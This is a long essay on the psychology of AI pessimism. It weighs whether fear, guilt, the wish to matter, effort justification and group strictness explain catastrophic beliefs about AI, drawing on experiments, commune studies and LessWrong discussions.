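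Kaj Sotala traced much of his distress over AI to guilt that he had also felt in other contexts, and guilt was among the common complaints in Greenberg's survey. Perhaps some people think a catastrophe is more likely partly because they feel they aren't doing enough about AI. But human extinction is very different from a burglary, and people can also feel guilty because they already believe that the danger is real and that they are neglecting it.

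### Expecting to fail, and wanting to matter

A student with excellent grades tells everyone she is going to fail her exam. She imagines everything that could go wrong, prepares for each possibility, and does well again. Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described this strategy in 1986 and called it defensive pessimism. Her prediction is unpleasant, and her record suggests it is wrong, but it makes a bad result less disappointing and lets her turn her anxiety into preparation.

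Some AI pessimists may be doing something similar. A person who doesn't expect to reach old age can't be disappointed if they don't, and a safety researcher who imagines every way a system could fail is doing her job well. But the student is predicting her own performance, which she can improve by working harder, while most people who expect an AI catastrophe have little influence over whether it happens. We can also check the student's forecast against her earlier grades, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check a pessimist's forecast against. The strategy seems most likely to explain pessimism among researchers and campaigners, whose own work may succeed or fail.

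Another motive is the wish to matter. According to the psychologist Arie Kruglanski's significance-quest theory, people have a basic need to feel important and worthy of respect. If they feel humiliated or insignificant, or see a chance to become important, they may adopt a cause that gives them a way to matter. Kruglanski has used the theory largely to explain violent extremism, but the need is ordinary, and people can satisfy it by raising children or running a food bank.

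If you are trying to save the human race, you matter enormously. The "high" Luisa Rodriguez felt when she first became convinced that human survival was at risk sounds a lot like this, and it shows how someone could want to believe something they dread. The theory fits some pessimists better than others. Someone who thinks that extinction is almost certain and that nobody can stop it has no heroic part to play, so the wish to matter should pull people toward thinking that the danger is great but that they could still make a difference.

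The theory applies equally well to optimists. An engineer who believes he is building a machine that will cure cancer can feel just as important as someone trying to stop him. The wish to matter may therefore explain why people are drawn to the idea that AI will transform the world, but it doesn't explain why some of them expect the transformation to kill everyone.

### Valentine's theory of older pain

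The writer Valentine has applied ideas like these directly to AI pessimists. He joined the community around LessWrong in 2011 and saw the early years of CFAR, the organization where Anna Salamon worked. GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of LessWrong, dates his post "Here's the exit" to November 21, 2022, and lists 180 comments under it.

In that post, Valentine argues that people who are terrified of AI are often avoiding an older, unbearable pain. Thinking hard about the end of the world distracts them from it without relieving it, much as drinking distracts an alcoholic. He doesn't deny that AI is dangerous. But he thinks a racing heart is a response to threats we can escape within minutes, so anyone whose heart races while reading about AI has lost touch with their surroundings. He advises such people to stop trying to think their way out of the fear and to pay attention to what they feel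 in their bodies.

In 2025 Valentine returned to the idea more tentatively. He begins with his parents, who had heard warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and later watched people panic about overpopulation, the Y2K bug and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. His father thought that people who couldn't face their own deaths were projecting their fear onto the world. Valentine suspects that the pain behind such fears may go back further, to infancy. He imagines very intelligent people who suffered before they had words or a clear sense of other people. They can't remember the pain, but it colors how everything looks to them. When they describe how doomed we all are and others agree, it feels a little like an adult answering a baby's cries. But agreement doesn't comfort them as being picked up would comfort a baby, so they have to sound the alarm more loudly.

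If this is right, the reply that AI pessimism is too costly to be wishful thinking gets cause and effect backwards. The pessimist was already anguished, and the belief gave her something to be anguished about. Believing it may even have made her feel better by letting her share her distress with other people.

Valentine offers little evidence for this. His parents' list of false alarms is a biased sample, because people rarely reminisce about warnings that turned out to be right. It also includes the Y2K bug, a real problem that people spent years fixing. His most vivid evidence is a story about himself. At a retreat in about 2015, he was explaining that humanity was ignoring its real problems when the facilitator told him that he seemed upset and offered him a hug. Valentine began to cry. The story shows that he was more upset than he had realized, as were many of the people Salamon talked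 to. It doesn't show that being upset had made him worry about AI, since he could just as well have been upset because he thought that everyone was going to die.

He says he isn't sure that anything like this is happening on LessWrong, and he grants that people who are confident in their view of AI could sensibly ignore his theory as "a hard-to-falsify distraction."

### What his readers said

Several readers replied to the 2022 post that their experience was nothing like this, yet they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. One of them said he would much rather be building new things than preventing disasters, and was disappointed that reality didn't match his preference. A commenter on the 2025 post considers a catastrophe before 2030 quite plausible but says the theory "doesn't describe my internal experience at all." He writes that he naturally drifts toward relaxing until OpenAI does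 something alarming and he has to check whether he was wrong to be optimistic.

Their testimony is some evidence, but weaker than it first appears, because the jealous husband doesn't feel biased either. Valentine says that people in this state can't step back from their pain to notice it, so he would expect them to deny it.

Other readers criticized this feature of the theory. One complained that it could be used to dismiss any concern. You could tell a baseball fan that he only cares about his team because he is addicted to suffering, and if he objected, you could blame his objection on the addiction. This seems to me a fair criticism of the 2022 version, which allows very little possibility that an objector is right.

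Some readers did recognize themselves in the post. One said that it closely described how he used to operate and that its advice would have helped him a great deal, but that he still thought AI might kill everyone. If his account is accurate, he got rid of the painful pattern while keeping the belief, so the two were separable in his case.

Another commenter under the 2025 post proposed a different motive. Believing that the world is about to end gives a person an excuse to avoid smaller problems, such as overdue bills or dirty dishes, and still feel brave for facing the apocalypse. This theory is simpler than Valentine's because it doesn't depend on events in infancy that nobody can remember. It is also easier to check, since we could look at whether people's bills started piling up before or after they became pessimists.

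Valentine suggested that if the situation still felt much the same in 2028, people should stop and reconsider their focus on doom. Habryka answered that most people he knew with short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so they would hardly be surprised if little had changed by 2028. Another reader pointed out that we would learn from a delay about when superhuman AI might arrive, but very little about how dangerous it would be.

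The most useful reply suggested a test that doesn't require waiting: compare the attention people give to gripping topics with the attention they give to important but dull ones. The commenter thought that forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive get more attention than their practical importance deserves, which supports Valentine's theory. But people also put a lot of work into interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, which has little emotional appeal. He concluded that the theory was basically right about one group of people and basically wrong about another, and guessed that the first group was larger. He gave no count, and people who disagree about AI will also disagree about which topics are important. Still, this is the right sort of test because it doesn't depend on people's accounts of their own feelings.

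### Which came first, the fear or the belief?

The simplest evidence is whether the fear or the belief came first. Meindertsma was calm for about seven years and frightened afterward, so his fear followed the belief. A commenter on Valentine's first post described two friends for whom the order seemed to be reversed. They were anxious, couldn't see why when their lives were going well, and settled on environmental collapse as the explanation. If someone had been anxious for years and her dread had moved from nuclear war to climate change to AI, that would be some reason to think the fear came first, although a person can also worry about all three because all three are dangerous.

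If fear sustains someone's pessimism about AI, we might expect them to lose interest once they calm down. In *sam's shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong, sam writes that he became steadily more anxious about extinction over about a year from March 2023. He says he is no longer anxious about the end of the world, only about things like giving presentations, but he is still working to prevent extinction. This may suggest that fear wasn't sustaining his belief, though he may have kept going out of habit or for the company.

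Forecasts that move in both directions are another good sign. In mid-2025, Kokotajlo said his timelines had lengthened by about a year, and that seeing this had been "really nice, psychologically". By November 2026, he expected superintelligence in 2027. He welcomed the longer timelines when he thought the evidence supported them, then gave up that relief when he changed his mind. Someone who needed a catastrophe to explain his own distress would probably have resisted the good news.

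An experiment would be more convincing than any of these cases, and psychologists have already run a suitable one on fear of spiders. Paredes-Mealla and colleagues describe a study of 58 people with this fear. Half practiced on 60 short scenarios, with feedback that taught them to judge danger by the facts and not by how anxious someone felt. They rated a real spider as less dangerous than the other group did, both right after the training and the next day, though they were no more willing to approach it. Researchers could give AI pessimists the same training and ask for their forecasts before and after. If the forecasts became less pessimistic without anyone learning anything new about AI, fear had been making them more pessimistic.

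Ordinary therapy would be a poorer test. In another study in the review, treatment reduced 36 people's anxiety but left most of their emotional reasoning unchanged. A pessimist might come out of therapy much happier and still treat any remaining fear as evidence of danger. Someone who first reached her view by reading technical papers could do this too, so even if her belief clearly came before her fear, the fear might now help sustain it.

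## Does sacrifice make people hold a belief more firmly?

A programmer who leaves a well-paid job to work on AI safety gives himself a new reason to want AI to be dangerous, because if it turns out to be safe, he gave up the money for nothing. This reason can't have made him an AI pessimist, since he didn't have it until he resigned, but it could make him slower to change his mind. Pessimists offer their sacrifices as evidence that they have no motive for their belief, and that argument is weaker if the sacrifices create one.

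Psychologists who expect this to happen usually rely on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger set out in a 1957 book. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts don't fit together, and it pushes them to change one of the thoughts. Effort justification is what the theory predicts for people who have worked or suffered for something. They will come to value it more, because "I went through a lot for this" fits badly with "this wasn't worth much." For the programmer, it would work like this:

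1. He knows that he gave up a good career because he thought AI was dangerous.
2. He reads something that suggests AI is less dangerous than he thought.
3. These two thoughts don't fit together, which makes him uncomfortable.
4. He can feel better by deciding that he didn't give up much (he never liked the job) or that the new evidence is poor.
5. The more he gave up, the harder it is to pretend that he didn't give up much, so the more likely he is to dismiss the evidence.

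A pessimist can also justify his sacrifices without holding his belief more firmly. He can tell himself that it was sensible to act on a 10% risk even if the risk now looks more like 5%, just as homeowners don't regret buying insurance when their house doesn't burn down. So if the theory is right, it should apply least to pessimists who acted on a modest probability and most to those who gave things up because they were sure.

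### Embarrassment and electric shocks

People who go through a lot to join a club often think highly of it, but this alone is weak evidence that the hardship raised their opinion, since anyone only mildly interested would have stayed away. Similarly, if the AI pessimists who have given up the most are also the most certain, they may already have been that certain before they gave anything up.

*The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (Aronson and Mills, 1959) avoided this problem by choosing at random who would suffer. The researchers recruited 63 college women to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex. A third first had to pass an "embarrassment test" by reading 12 obscene words and two vivid sex scenes aloud to the experimenter. Another third read aloud five milder words, such as "virgin" and "petting," and the rest joined without a test.

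Each woman then put on headphones and listened to what she thought was a live meeting of her new group. She actually heard a recording of three students mumbling about the sexual behavior of animals. Aronson and Mills had made the discussion as dull as they could so that the women would have something to justify. The women rated the discussion and the participants on 17 scales from 0 to 15.

| Entry test | Women | Average total rating (out of 255) | Average per scale (out of 15) |
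|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 166.7 | 9.8 |
| Mild | 21 | 171.1 | 10.1 |
| Severe | 21 | 195.3 | 11.5 |

The women who took the severe test gave ratings about 0.7 standard deviations higher than those who took the mild one, a fairly large difference for an experiment of this kind. But with so few women in each group, the results are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.7 points per scale. The mild test made no appreciable difference, which suggests that people feel no need to justify a slightly unpleasant experience. If the same is true of AI pessimism, a little teasing from relatives wouldn't make people hold the belief more firmly.

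Something other than embarrassment may explain the higher ratings. The sex scenes might have excited the women or made them curious about the group, or the women might have been relieved that the meeting was so tame, or pleased with themselves for passing. Gerard and Mathewson (1966), in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*, tried to rule out these explanations by using electric shocks instead of sex scenes. The British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015) describes the procedure. The researchers told women that the study tested how well they could control their emotions. They sprayed the women with perfume from the ceiling, showed them paintings by Picasso and Matisse, played them a recording of a gunfight, and gave them three electric shocks. Half of the women got strong shocks and half got weak ones. Afterward, everyone listened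 to a worthless discussion about cheating in college.

Half of the women believed they were trying to get into a discussion club, and the other half thought the shocks were part of a psychology experiment. Only the women who thought they were joining a club gave the discussion higher ratings after strong shocks. If strong shocks made any dull conversation seem pleasant by comparison, or if people were simply glad when the shocks stopped, ratings would have risen in both groups. Gerard and Mathewson also told some women that they had passed the test and others that they had failed. Those who had passed thought less of the discussion, so pride at passing doesn't explain the result either.

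These experiments are the best evidence for effort justification, and the second is especially hard to explain any other way. Later support is weaker. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the original experiment with 70 people and found that the effect of a severe initiation depended on whether participants also got a reward for completing it. The British Psychological Society counts this as a failed replication but blames the initiation, which consisted of subtraction problems.

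In both early experiments, the women gave their opinion of a boring conversation minutes after hearing it, rather than their belief in a claim about the world. No fact could have shown them to be wrong, and it is easy to be generous about how interesting something was. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 40% is making a claim that other people will challenge, and she may have to defend it for years, though the lack of clear evidence still leaves room for bias.

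### Ditches, roll calls and parties

Real initiations can be far more unpleasant than reading rude words aloud. Lodewijkx and Syroit (2001), in *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations*, compared newcomers to two Dutch student organizations. One took about 200 women to a campsite for a week, gave them new names and identical baglike clothes, and banned watches. The women dug ditches, got little food or sleep, and stood through roll calls that could last four hours. Over the next week and a half, they also attended evening gatherings where older members might humiliate them in front of everyone. The other organization took its 47 newcomers, both men and women, camping too, but they kept their own names and clothes and were allowed to drink.

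Lodewijkx and Syroit questioned the newcomers during the camp and again a week or two after the initiation. They found no support for the idea that the harsher initiation made people like their organization more. How severe the newcomers found the initiation was barely correlated with how much they liked the group (−0.13 to −0.04). Those in a worse mood liked it less. Newcomers who often stopped to chat and joke with others liked the group more (a correlation of 0.36 during the camp and 0.24 afterward).

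The comparison is rough, because the organizations also differed in size, politics and the sex of their members. But one flaw should have biased the results toward effort justification. Eighteen women in the harsher organization canceled or went home in the first week, so the results probably left out some of those who disliked it most.

Cimino and Thomas (2022), in *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?*, studied actual hazing, which means making newcomers go through humiliating or painful ordeals. Groups that haze rarely let researchers in, but Aldo Cimino persuaded an American fraternity to let him survey six successive groups of recruits. According to Kent State University's *Groundbreaking Study of Fraternity Hazing Co-Authored by Kent State Researcher*, the recruits answered questions at five points over about ten weeks, rating how harsh and how much fun the process had been.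 They also rated their solidarity with the fraternity and each other, which the researchers measured in seven ways to avoid the objection that they had picked the wrong measure.

The recruits grew closer over time, but the harsh parts of the hazing contributed little. In The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022), Cimino says that severity and solidarity had some slight positive relationships, but that the effect of having fun "dwarfed" them.

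This is strong evidence against the popular idea that hazing holds fraternities together, though Cimino warns that one study can't settle the question. It is weaker evidence against effort justification. Everyone joined the same fraternity, so we don't know how recruits would have felt with no hazing at all. The fraternity also threw parties, and recruits who are enjoying themselves don't have much to justify, whereas Aronson and Mills made their discussion deliberately tedious.

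In this respect, some AI pessimists are more like the fraternity's recruits than the women with the headphones. Igor Ivanov enjoys the work, and Ben Pace made close friends through it. If they find it hard to leave, enjoyment is a more obvious reason than a need to justify their suffering.

Cimino suggests that hazing may instead drive away recruits who aren't committed. This could make a group's members look firmer without making any of them firmer. Suppose 100 people hear the case for AI pessimism, and half of them end up 80% sure that it is right and the other half 20% sure. Their average is 50%. If campaigning about AI means losing friends, perhaps 40 of the first half will do it, but only 10 of the second. The average among the campaigners is then

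(40 × 80% + 10 × 20%) / 50 = 68%,

although nobody has changed their mind. (Strict churches and communes may filter their members in much the same way.) A critic who notices that people who have sacrificed a lot are unusually confident can't conclude that the sacrifices made them so.

### What 39 laboratories tested

The commentary *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* adds military conscription to the evidence against dissonance theory, arguing that being made to serve doesn't lead people to justify their service. But conscripts have no choice, and supporters of the theory have long held that the effect depends on choice. If someone forced you to do something unpleasant, you can blame them and don't need to persuade yourself that it was worthwhile. Pessimists who leave good jobs do so freely, so the theory should apply to them even if it fails for conscripts.

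*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of dissonance theory so far, with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Its main question was whether choice matters. Induced compliance means getting people to argue for something they disagree with. For example, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favor of them. The experimenters remind some students that they are free to refuse and instruct the others to write. According to the theory, those reminded that they could refuse should feel more dissonance and move further toward the position in their essay.

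Whether people had a choice made no significant difference to their attitudes. The earlier experiment that this project was based on had reported a very large effect, of 2.4 standard deviations, but with only ten people in each group. In the new results, people who wrote against their own opinion did end up with different attitudes from people who wrote about something neutral.

The replication is strong evidence against the idea that free choice triggers dissonance, at least when people write essays. It doesn't show that effort justification is false, because nobody in it had to suffer or give anything up, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the older experiments. Sleegers (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentaries on the project, describes small samples and other weak methods as common across dissonance research. Aronson and Mills's experiment had only 21 women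 in each group.

The difference from the neutral essay matters for AI pessimists who speak in public, because people who have to think up arguments for a claim may come to find it more convincing. If so, a campaigner who explains every week why AI is dangerous could grow surer of it without sacrificing anything or wanting to stay consistent with past statements, which is the motive Andrew Ng suspects in alarmists. A company spokesman who regularly argues that AI is safe could become more convinced in the same way.

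### The flood that never came

The most famous evidence that people cling to costly beliefs is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger and his fellow psychologists Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It follows Dorothy Martin, a housewife in suburban Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she came to believe from these messages that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before.

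Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health center, and his wife Lillian. The university forced Charles out shortly before the flood was due, because he kept trying to convert people, including student patients. Newspapers made fun of him and Martin. The three psychologists and several paid observers had joined the group, posing as believers.

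On December 20 the followers gathered at Martin's house. They had practiced a password and removed all the metal from their clothes. Several times Martin told them to hurry into the backyard because the saucers were coming, and each time they came back inside. Early the next morning she received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that there would be no flood. The members had turned away most reporters until then, but now they called the newspapers themselves.

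Festinger and his coauthors concluded that people who are deeply invested in a belief and have other believers around them will hold on to it when events prove it wrong, and will try harder to convert others. Laughead seemed to be a clear example. During the night he had told Riecken, "I've given up just about everything. I've cut every bridge." He also said, "I can't afford to doubt." If people do behave this way, an AI pessimist who points to everything she has given up is describing the sort of person who would keep believing whatever happened.

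### What the archives showed

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with newly unsealed notes from Festinger's papers and with UFO magazines of the time. He concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew this.

The group had been recruiting energetically all along. A UFO magazine had printed two of Charles Laughead's letters about the prophecy, the group was planning a book, and Martin's work with high school students had got her into trouble with the local police. In early December she and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. The psychologists treated this conversation as part of a period when the group made little effort to recruit. But they presented Martin's hour-and-a-half lecture to an Air Force sergeant on December 18 as an example of how keen the group had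 become.

The belief didn't last either. The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted." Martin spent the rest of her life teaching people about messages from space, and her later followers collected her teachings in 24 volumes. According to Kelly, the volumes contain no defense of the flood prophecy or of the message that explained away its failure.

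The psychologists also did much to cause the events they reported. The group revered Riecken, and Martin had told him that he was God's favorite son. After the saucers failed to appear, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed, and Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead answered with the speech about cutting every bridge. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened at once and began to write the message about the light.

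So in both of the book's most memorable examples of faith surviving failure, the believers were responding to a researcher they took for a spiritual authority. Laughead said he had struggled with his own doubts over the previous few months, so he may have been encouraging himself as well as Riecken. Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, won the Laugheads' trust by claiming to have dreamed that a luminous man saved her from a flood. She later faked messages from aliens for one of the members. When a psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams revealed that she herself was a researcher and told the psychologist to stop investigating.

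Kelly's case against the book is strong, but some of his evidence that people stopped believing is indirect. People may leave an embarrassing episode out of their teachings without deciding they were wrong about it. He grants that the members acted as though they still believed for up to several days, and he found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted. The couple kept believing in messages from space, and waited for another saucer in May 1955 after a different psychic predicted one.

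Kelly doesn't count this as belief surviving failure, because Festinger and his coauthors were writing about Martin's prophecy and not about aliens in general. That is a fair reading of the book, but the Laugheads' case is still relevant to whether sacrifice entrenches belief, because they lost a great deal and kept their wider view of the world. It isn't good evidence for effort justification, though, because they were committed to that view before they met Martin. Charles had already lost his job once for promoting such ideas, and the university had taken him back. He seems to have been willing to risk his career for a belief, which explains both the sacrifice and the persistence.

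Kelly also reviews what happened to other groups. A Pentecostal group studied in 1962 did not start recruiting when its apocalypse failed to arrive. A Baha'i group that wrongly predicted an apocalypse lost members, conviction and enthusiasm. Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end several times, did less to win converts after a failure. Some scholars of religion argue that groups usually survive a failed prophecy, but Kelly answers that surviving groups are much easier to find and study. Of the five groups that one influential review counted as survivors, he says, two had broken up immediately and one had lost many members.

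AI pessimists seldom see a prediction fail as clearly as Martin's followers did on the morning of December 21. A pessimist who gets the date of superhuman AI wrong can still reasonably think it will be dangerous, so she has less to explain away than they did. A mistaken belief could therefore last for decades without dissonance to sustain it.

### Suffering together

Another theory concerns loyalty more than belief. Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that a person treats a threat to the group as a threat to herself. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and his colleagues think that going through something terrible together can fuse people, because they keep thinking about the experience, it becomes part of who they are, and they feel that only those who were there share it.

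For *Brothers in Arms* (2014), Whitehouse and his colleagues surveyed 179 Libyans who had joined the 2011 uprising against Muammar Gaddafi. Most reported this kind of bond with both their families and their battalions. When they had to pick one, front-line fighters were more likely than men in support roles to pick the battalion.

This fits the theory, but men weren't assigned to the front at random, and those who felt closest to their comrades may have been more willing to fight. The result also seems to conflict with Cimino and Thomas, since fraternity recruits suffer together too. Perhaps hazing isn't terrible enough to have the same effect, or perhaps it matters that the recruits' own group hurts them, whereas the Libyans faced a common enemy.

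Either way, most AI pessimists' suffering isn't much like this. Lying awake over a forecast is usually private. Campaigners who get arrested together would be a closer match, as would employees who resign as a group after a long fight with their managers. They might stay loyal to each other for life. But a man can be willing to die for his battalion without being any surer that it will win, and a campaigner could be devoted to her friends while her estimate of the danger fell, though she might find it hard to tell them.

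### What a later sacrifice can explain

Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to forfeit his OpenAI equity in 2024 because he already thought the company was acting dangerously, so the sacrifice can't explain why he came to think so. In this simple form, effort justification doesn't support the claim that people become AI pessimists because pessimism benefits them. At most, it could explain why some of them remain pessimists when they would otherwise have changed their minds.

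Most sacrifices are more gradual, though, which makes it harder to separate the effect of belief on sacrifice from the effect of sacrifice on belief. A student who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe gives up her weekends to read about AI. A year later she puts the chance at 15% and changes her major, and after that she turns down a job at a bank. She already believes to some degree before each sacrifice, and she believes more strongly afterward. If effort justification is real, it could account for part of the increase, but so could everything she has read.

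There is little evidence that sacrifice makes people hold a belief more firmly, or that it does so for beliefs like AI pessimism. Two small experiments from the middle of the last century show that people sometimes think better of a dull group after suffering to join it. Studies of students who went through long and sometimes brutal initiations found little or no such effect. The best-known story of people clinging to a belief they had made sacrifices for is largely untrue. It is still plausible that a person who has given up a career finds it hard to admit that she didn't need to, and many people will recognize the feeling from smaller mistakes. But a critic can't treat the effect as an established fact about AI pessimists.

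People can also easily mistake ordinary confidence for entrenchment. Suppose a campaigner is 90% sure that AI will end in catastrophe and her brother is 20% sure. They both read a reassuring result that is twice as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, each should halve the odds of catastrophe. Her odds should fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%, and his from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, or about 11%. She will still seem entrenched to him, even though they have given the evidence the same weight.

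If she only came down to 88%, her odds would have fallen by less than a fifth when they should have halved. We might then suspect that something besides the evidence was keeping her estimate high, though it could be her current job rather than her past sacrifices. Someone who gave up a fortune ten years ago and now works as a gardener would be a better test of effort justification, because he has no AI safety job to protect.

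## Can a group make a costly belief worth holding?

The economist Laurence Iannaccone thinks a man who gives up alcohol, wears a heavy black coat in July and gives a tenth of his income to his congregation may be better off because of his religion, partly because it makes these demands. *Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) treats a religion as a club whose members supply most of what they enjoy about it, such as the singing, the company and the help when someone falls ill. Such clubs attract free riders, who take the benefits and leave the work to others. Members can't easily tell who the free riders are, but they can adopt rules so tiresome that only people who care a great deal about the club will follow them.

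Iannaccone extended the argument in "Why Strict Churches Are Strong" (1994). As Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) explains, strict churches have fewer free riders and can therefore offer more to the people who stay. The rules also affect how members spend their time. A man who isn't allowed to drink gets less out of a night with his old friends, so he is more likely to spend it at church.

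Iannaccone applies the model to political parties, fraternities and work groups as well as religions. If it also fits AI pessimists, it weakens the costly-belief reply, since members in this model benefit so much from the group partly because belonging requires sacrifice.

### When paying a price leaves you better off

Suppose four people belong to a club, and each has ten free evenings a month. An evening spent elsewhere is worth 1 point. A member's month is then worth

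(10 − *g*) × (1 − *s*) + *r* × *T*.

The number of evenings she gives to the club is *g*, and the total that all four members give is *T*. Each of those *T* evenings is worth *r* to her, and *s* is the fraction of her pleasure in other evenings that the club's rules spoil. The formula is adapted from *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013), but the numbers below are invented.

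A committed member gives eight evenings to the club and gets 0.4 points from every evening that anyone gives, including her own. A half-hearted member gives none and gets 0.2 points from each evening the others give. A strict club's rules halve the pleasure of evenings elsewhere, and a lax club has no rules.

| Situation | Committed member | Half-hearted member |
|---|---|---|
| Stays home | 10 | 10 |
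| Lax club, two members of each kind | 8.4 | 13.2 |
| Strict club, three committed and one half-hearted | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| Strict club, four committed | 13.8 | – |

In the lax club, half-hearted members do very well, and committed members would be better off at home. Under the strict rules, half-hearted members are slightly better off at home, so they leave. A committed member loses 1 point under these rules, because they spoil half the pleasure of her two remaining evenings. But she gains 6.4 points when two people who give eight evenings each replace two who gave none, so she ends up better off, even though the rules on their own look like a sacrifice.

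She gains only if other committed people take the empty places. If the two half-hearted members left and nobody replaced them, her month would be worth 7.4 points, less than in the lax club. Strictness should therefore help most where places are scarce, as in a shared house or a small research team. A petition against superhuman AI can take any number of signatures, and a half-hearted one doesn't harm the other signers.

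Aimone and colleagues tested the idea on 120 students, who played for money in groups of four. Each student had ten tokens to keep or put into a group account. A kept token was worth one experimental dollar, while a token in the group account paid 40 cents to each of the four members. In one version of the game, students also chose what share of their kept tokens' value to destroy, from 5% to 45%, and the experimenters grouped them with people who had made similar choices.

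In the first round of this version, students who had already played the ordinary game gave an average of 3.75 tokens in groups that destroyed more than the minimum and 1.34 in other groups. Free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did, chose to destroy more than the minimum only about 16% of the time, compared with 42% to 59% for everyone else. Members of the groups that destroyed more also earned slightly more on average, though they ran a greater risk of losing out. A pointless cost can therefore bring cooperative people together even when, like these students, they are anonymous and share no doctrine.

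### Two centuries of communes

Real communes are a harder test, because members who share their work and property have to deal with free riders every day. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) used records of the rules and rituals that 83 American communes imposed on their members in the 19th century. It tested the theory that religious demands are costly signals, meaning acts that show commitment because an uncommitted person would not find them worth doing. Religious communes with a larger number of costly requirements lasted longer, but the number made no clear difference among secular communes.

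Most AI pessimists have secular reasons for their pessimism, so this result counts against a simple version of the charge, in which any group can bind its members by making them suffer. Sosis has suggested that religious demands work because they rest on claims nobody can test. If God forbids coffee, a member can't check whether the ban is useful. A secular commune that bans coffee has to give a practical reason, and members will complain if the reason is bad.

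AI pessimism falls somewhere between belief in a divine command and a practical belief that experience can test. People argue constantly about the reasons for it, which believers in a divine command have less need to do, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction in advance. A researcher who works weekends because the world may end soon has a practical reason for her sacrifice, but nothing she experiences on an ordinary weekend could refute it.

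Other explanations also fit the commune records. A commune that lasts fifty years has more time to invent rules than one that collapses after two, so survival could cause strictness rather than the reverse. And secular communes tended to ask less of their members, so any effect of strictness among them is harder to detect.

Modern communes give the theory less support. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) followed 454 of them from 1995 to 2000, during which time 85 disbanded. Of those that charged a fee to join, 88% survived, compared with 83% of those that didn't. Communes that required members to share their income did no better than the rest (83% and 84%). Neither difference was statistically significant, with or without controls for other factors. The communes most likely to survive were larger and older, and owned their land.

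Religion itself seemed to help at first, since 86% of religious communes survived, compared with 78% of the others. But this advantage also faded once the analysis accounted for size, age and land. In fairness to Iannaccone, a joining fee is a poor measure of strictness, because someone can pay it once and then live as he likes. The data also didn't cover dress, diet or celibacy. Bader and colleagues left out 96 communes they couldn't trace, many of which had probably failed.

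### Friends first, doctrine later

Even where strictness holds a group together, the model explains why people stay but not why they believe. *The Market for Martyrs* (Iannaccone, 2006) discusses how the two are related. Most of the article is about suicide terrorism, which has nothing to do with AI pessimists, but it begins with what sociologists learned about the new religious movements of the 1960s and 1970s. The typical convert was healthy, intelligent and well educated. Membership was "costly—but not crazy," because people got friendship and purpose in return.

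In the 1960s the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied an early American branch of the Unification Church, known to outsiders as the Moonies. The branch then consisted of about a dozen young adults who had just moved from Oregon to San Francisco. Its leader's lectures and press releases had won no converts, and neither did the group's later radio spots. Everyone who joined was already a friend or relative of a member or became close to one first. Members later said they had joined because the church's teachings were irresistible. Lofland and Stark knew this was untrue because they had met these people earlier, when most of them still found the teachings quite odd.

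This is a reason to be cautious about people's accounts of their own conversion. Many AI pessimists say the arguments convinced them, and many are surely right, but the Moonies gave the same explanation for their own beliefs. Iannaccone adds that members can sacrifice a great deal while still having serious doubts. A heavy sacrifice may therefore be better evidence of devotion to friends or a cause than of certainty.

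The same research shows that a group's pull is usually weak. Of the people who visited a Moonie center, fewer than one in 200 were still in the movement two years later. An AI pessimist can also adopt the belief without joining a group. Igor Ivanov enjoyed belonging to the group, but only after the belief had frightened him. Someone frightened by a book before meeting another pessimist can't have picked up the fear from her friends, though they may help to keep it going.

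### Why ridicule can make a belief more valuable

Iannaccone's model requires sacrifices that other members can see, because they use them to judge who is committed. As TaxProf Blog's *The Economics of Religion* (2026) puts it, "you can't verify what a stranger believes. You can observe what he sacrifices." Lying awake alone doesn't show others that a pessimist is committed, but taking a pay cut or moving across the country to work on AI safety does, even if she doesn't intend it to.

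Ridicule is easy to see, and it comes from outsiders without any effort by the group. Carvalho observes in *Religious Clubs* that unusual clothes, speech and eating habits stigmatize believers in the wider society, which hurts them but also helps the group. In the club example, ridicule would raise *s*. If a woman's college friends roll their eyes whenever she mentions AI, she enjoys evenings with them less, and evenings with other pessimists look better by comparison. Her losses outside the group and her gains inside it are therefore connected, so we can't assume that more ridicule makes her more likely to give up the belief.

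The philosophers Eric Funkhouser and Daniel Williams have applied similar reasoning to beliefs. Funkhouser argued in 2017 that people hold some beliefs partly because of what they signal to others. Williams argues in "Socially Adaptive Belief" that people unconsciously anticipate how others will react to their beliefs, and drift toward beliefs that will earn approval. Sincerity helps people win that approval because someone who really believes something is usually more convincing than someone who is pretending.

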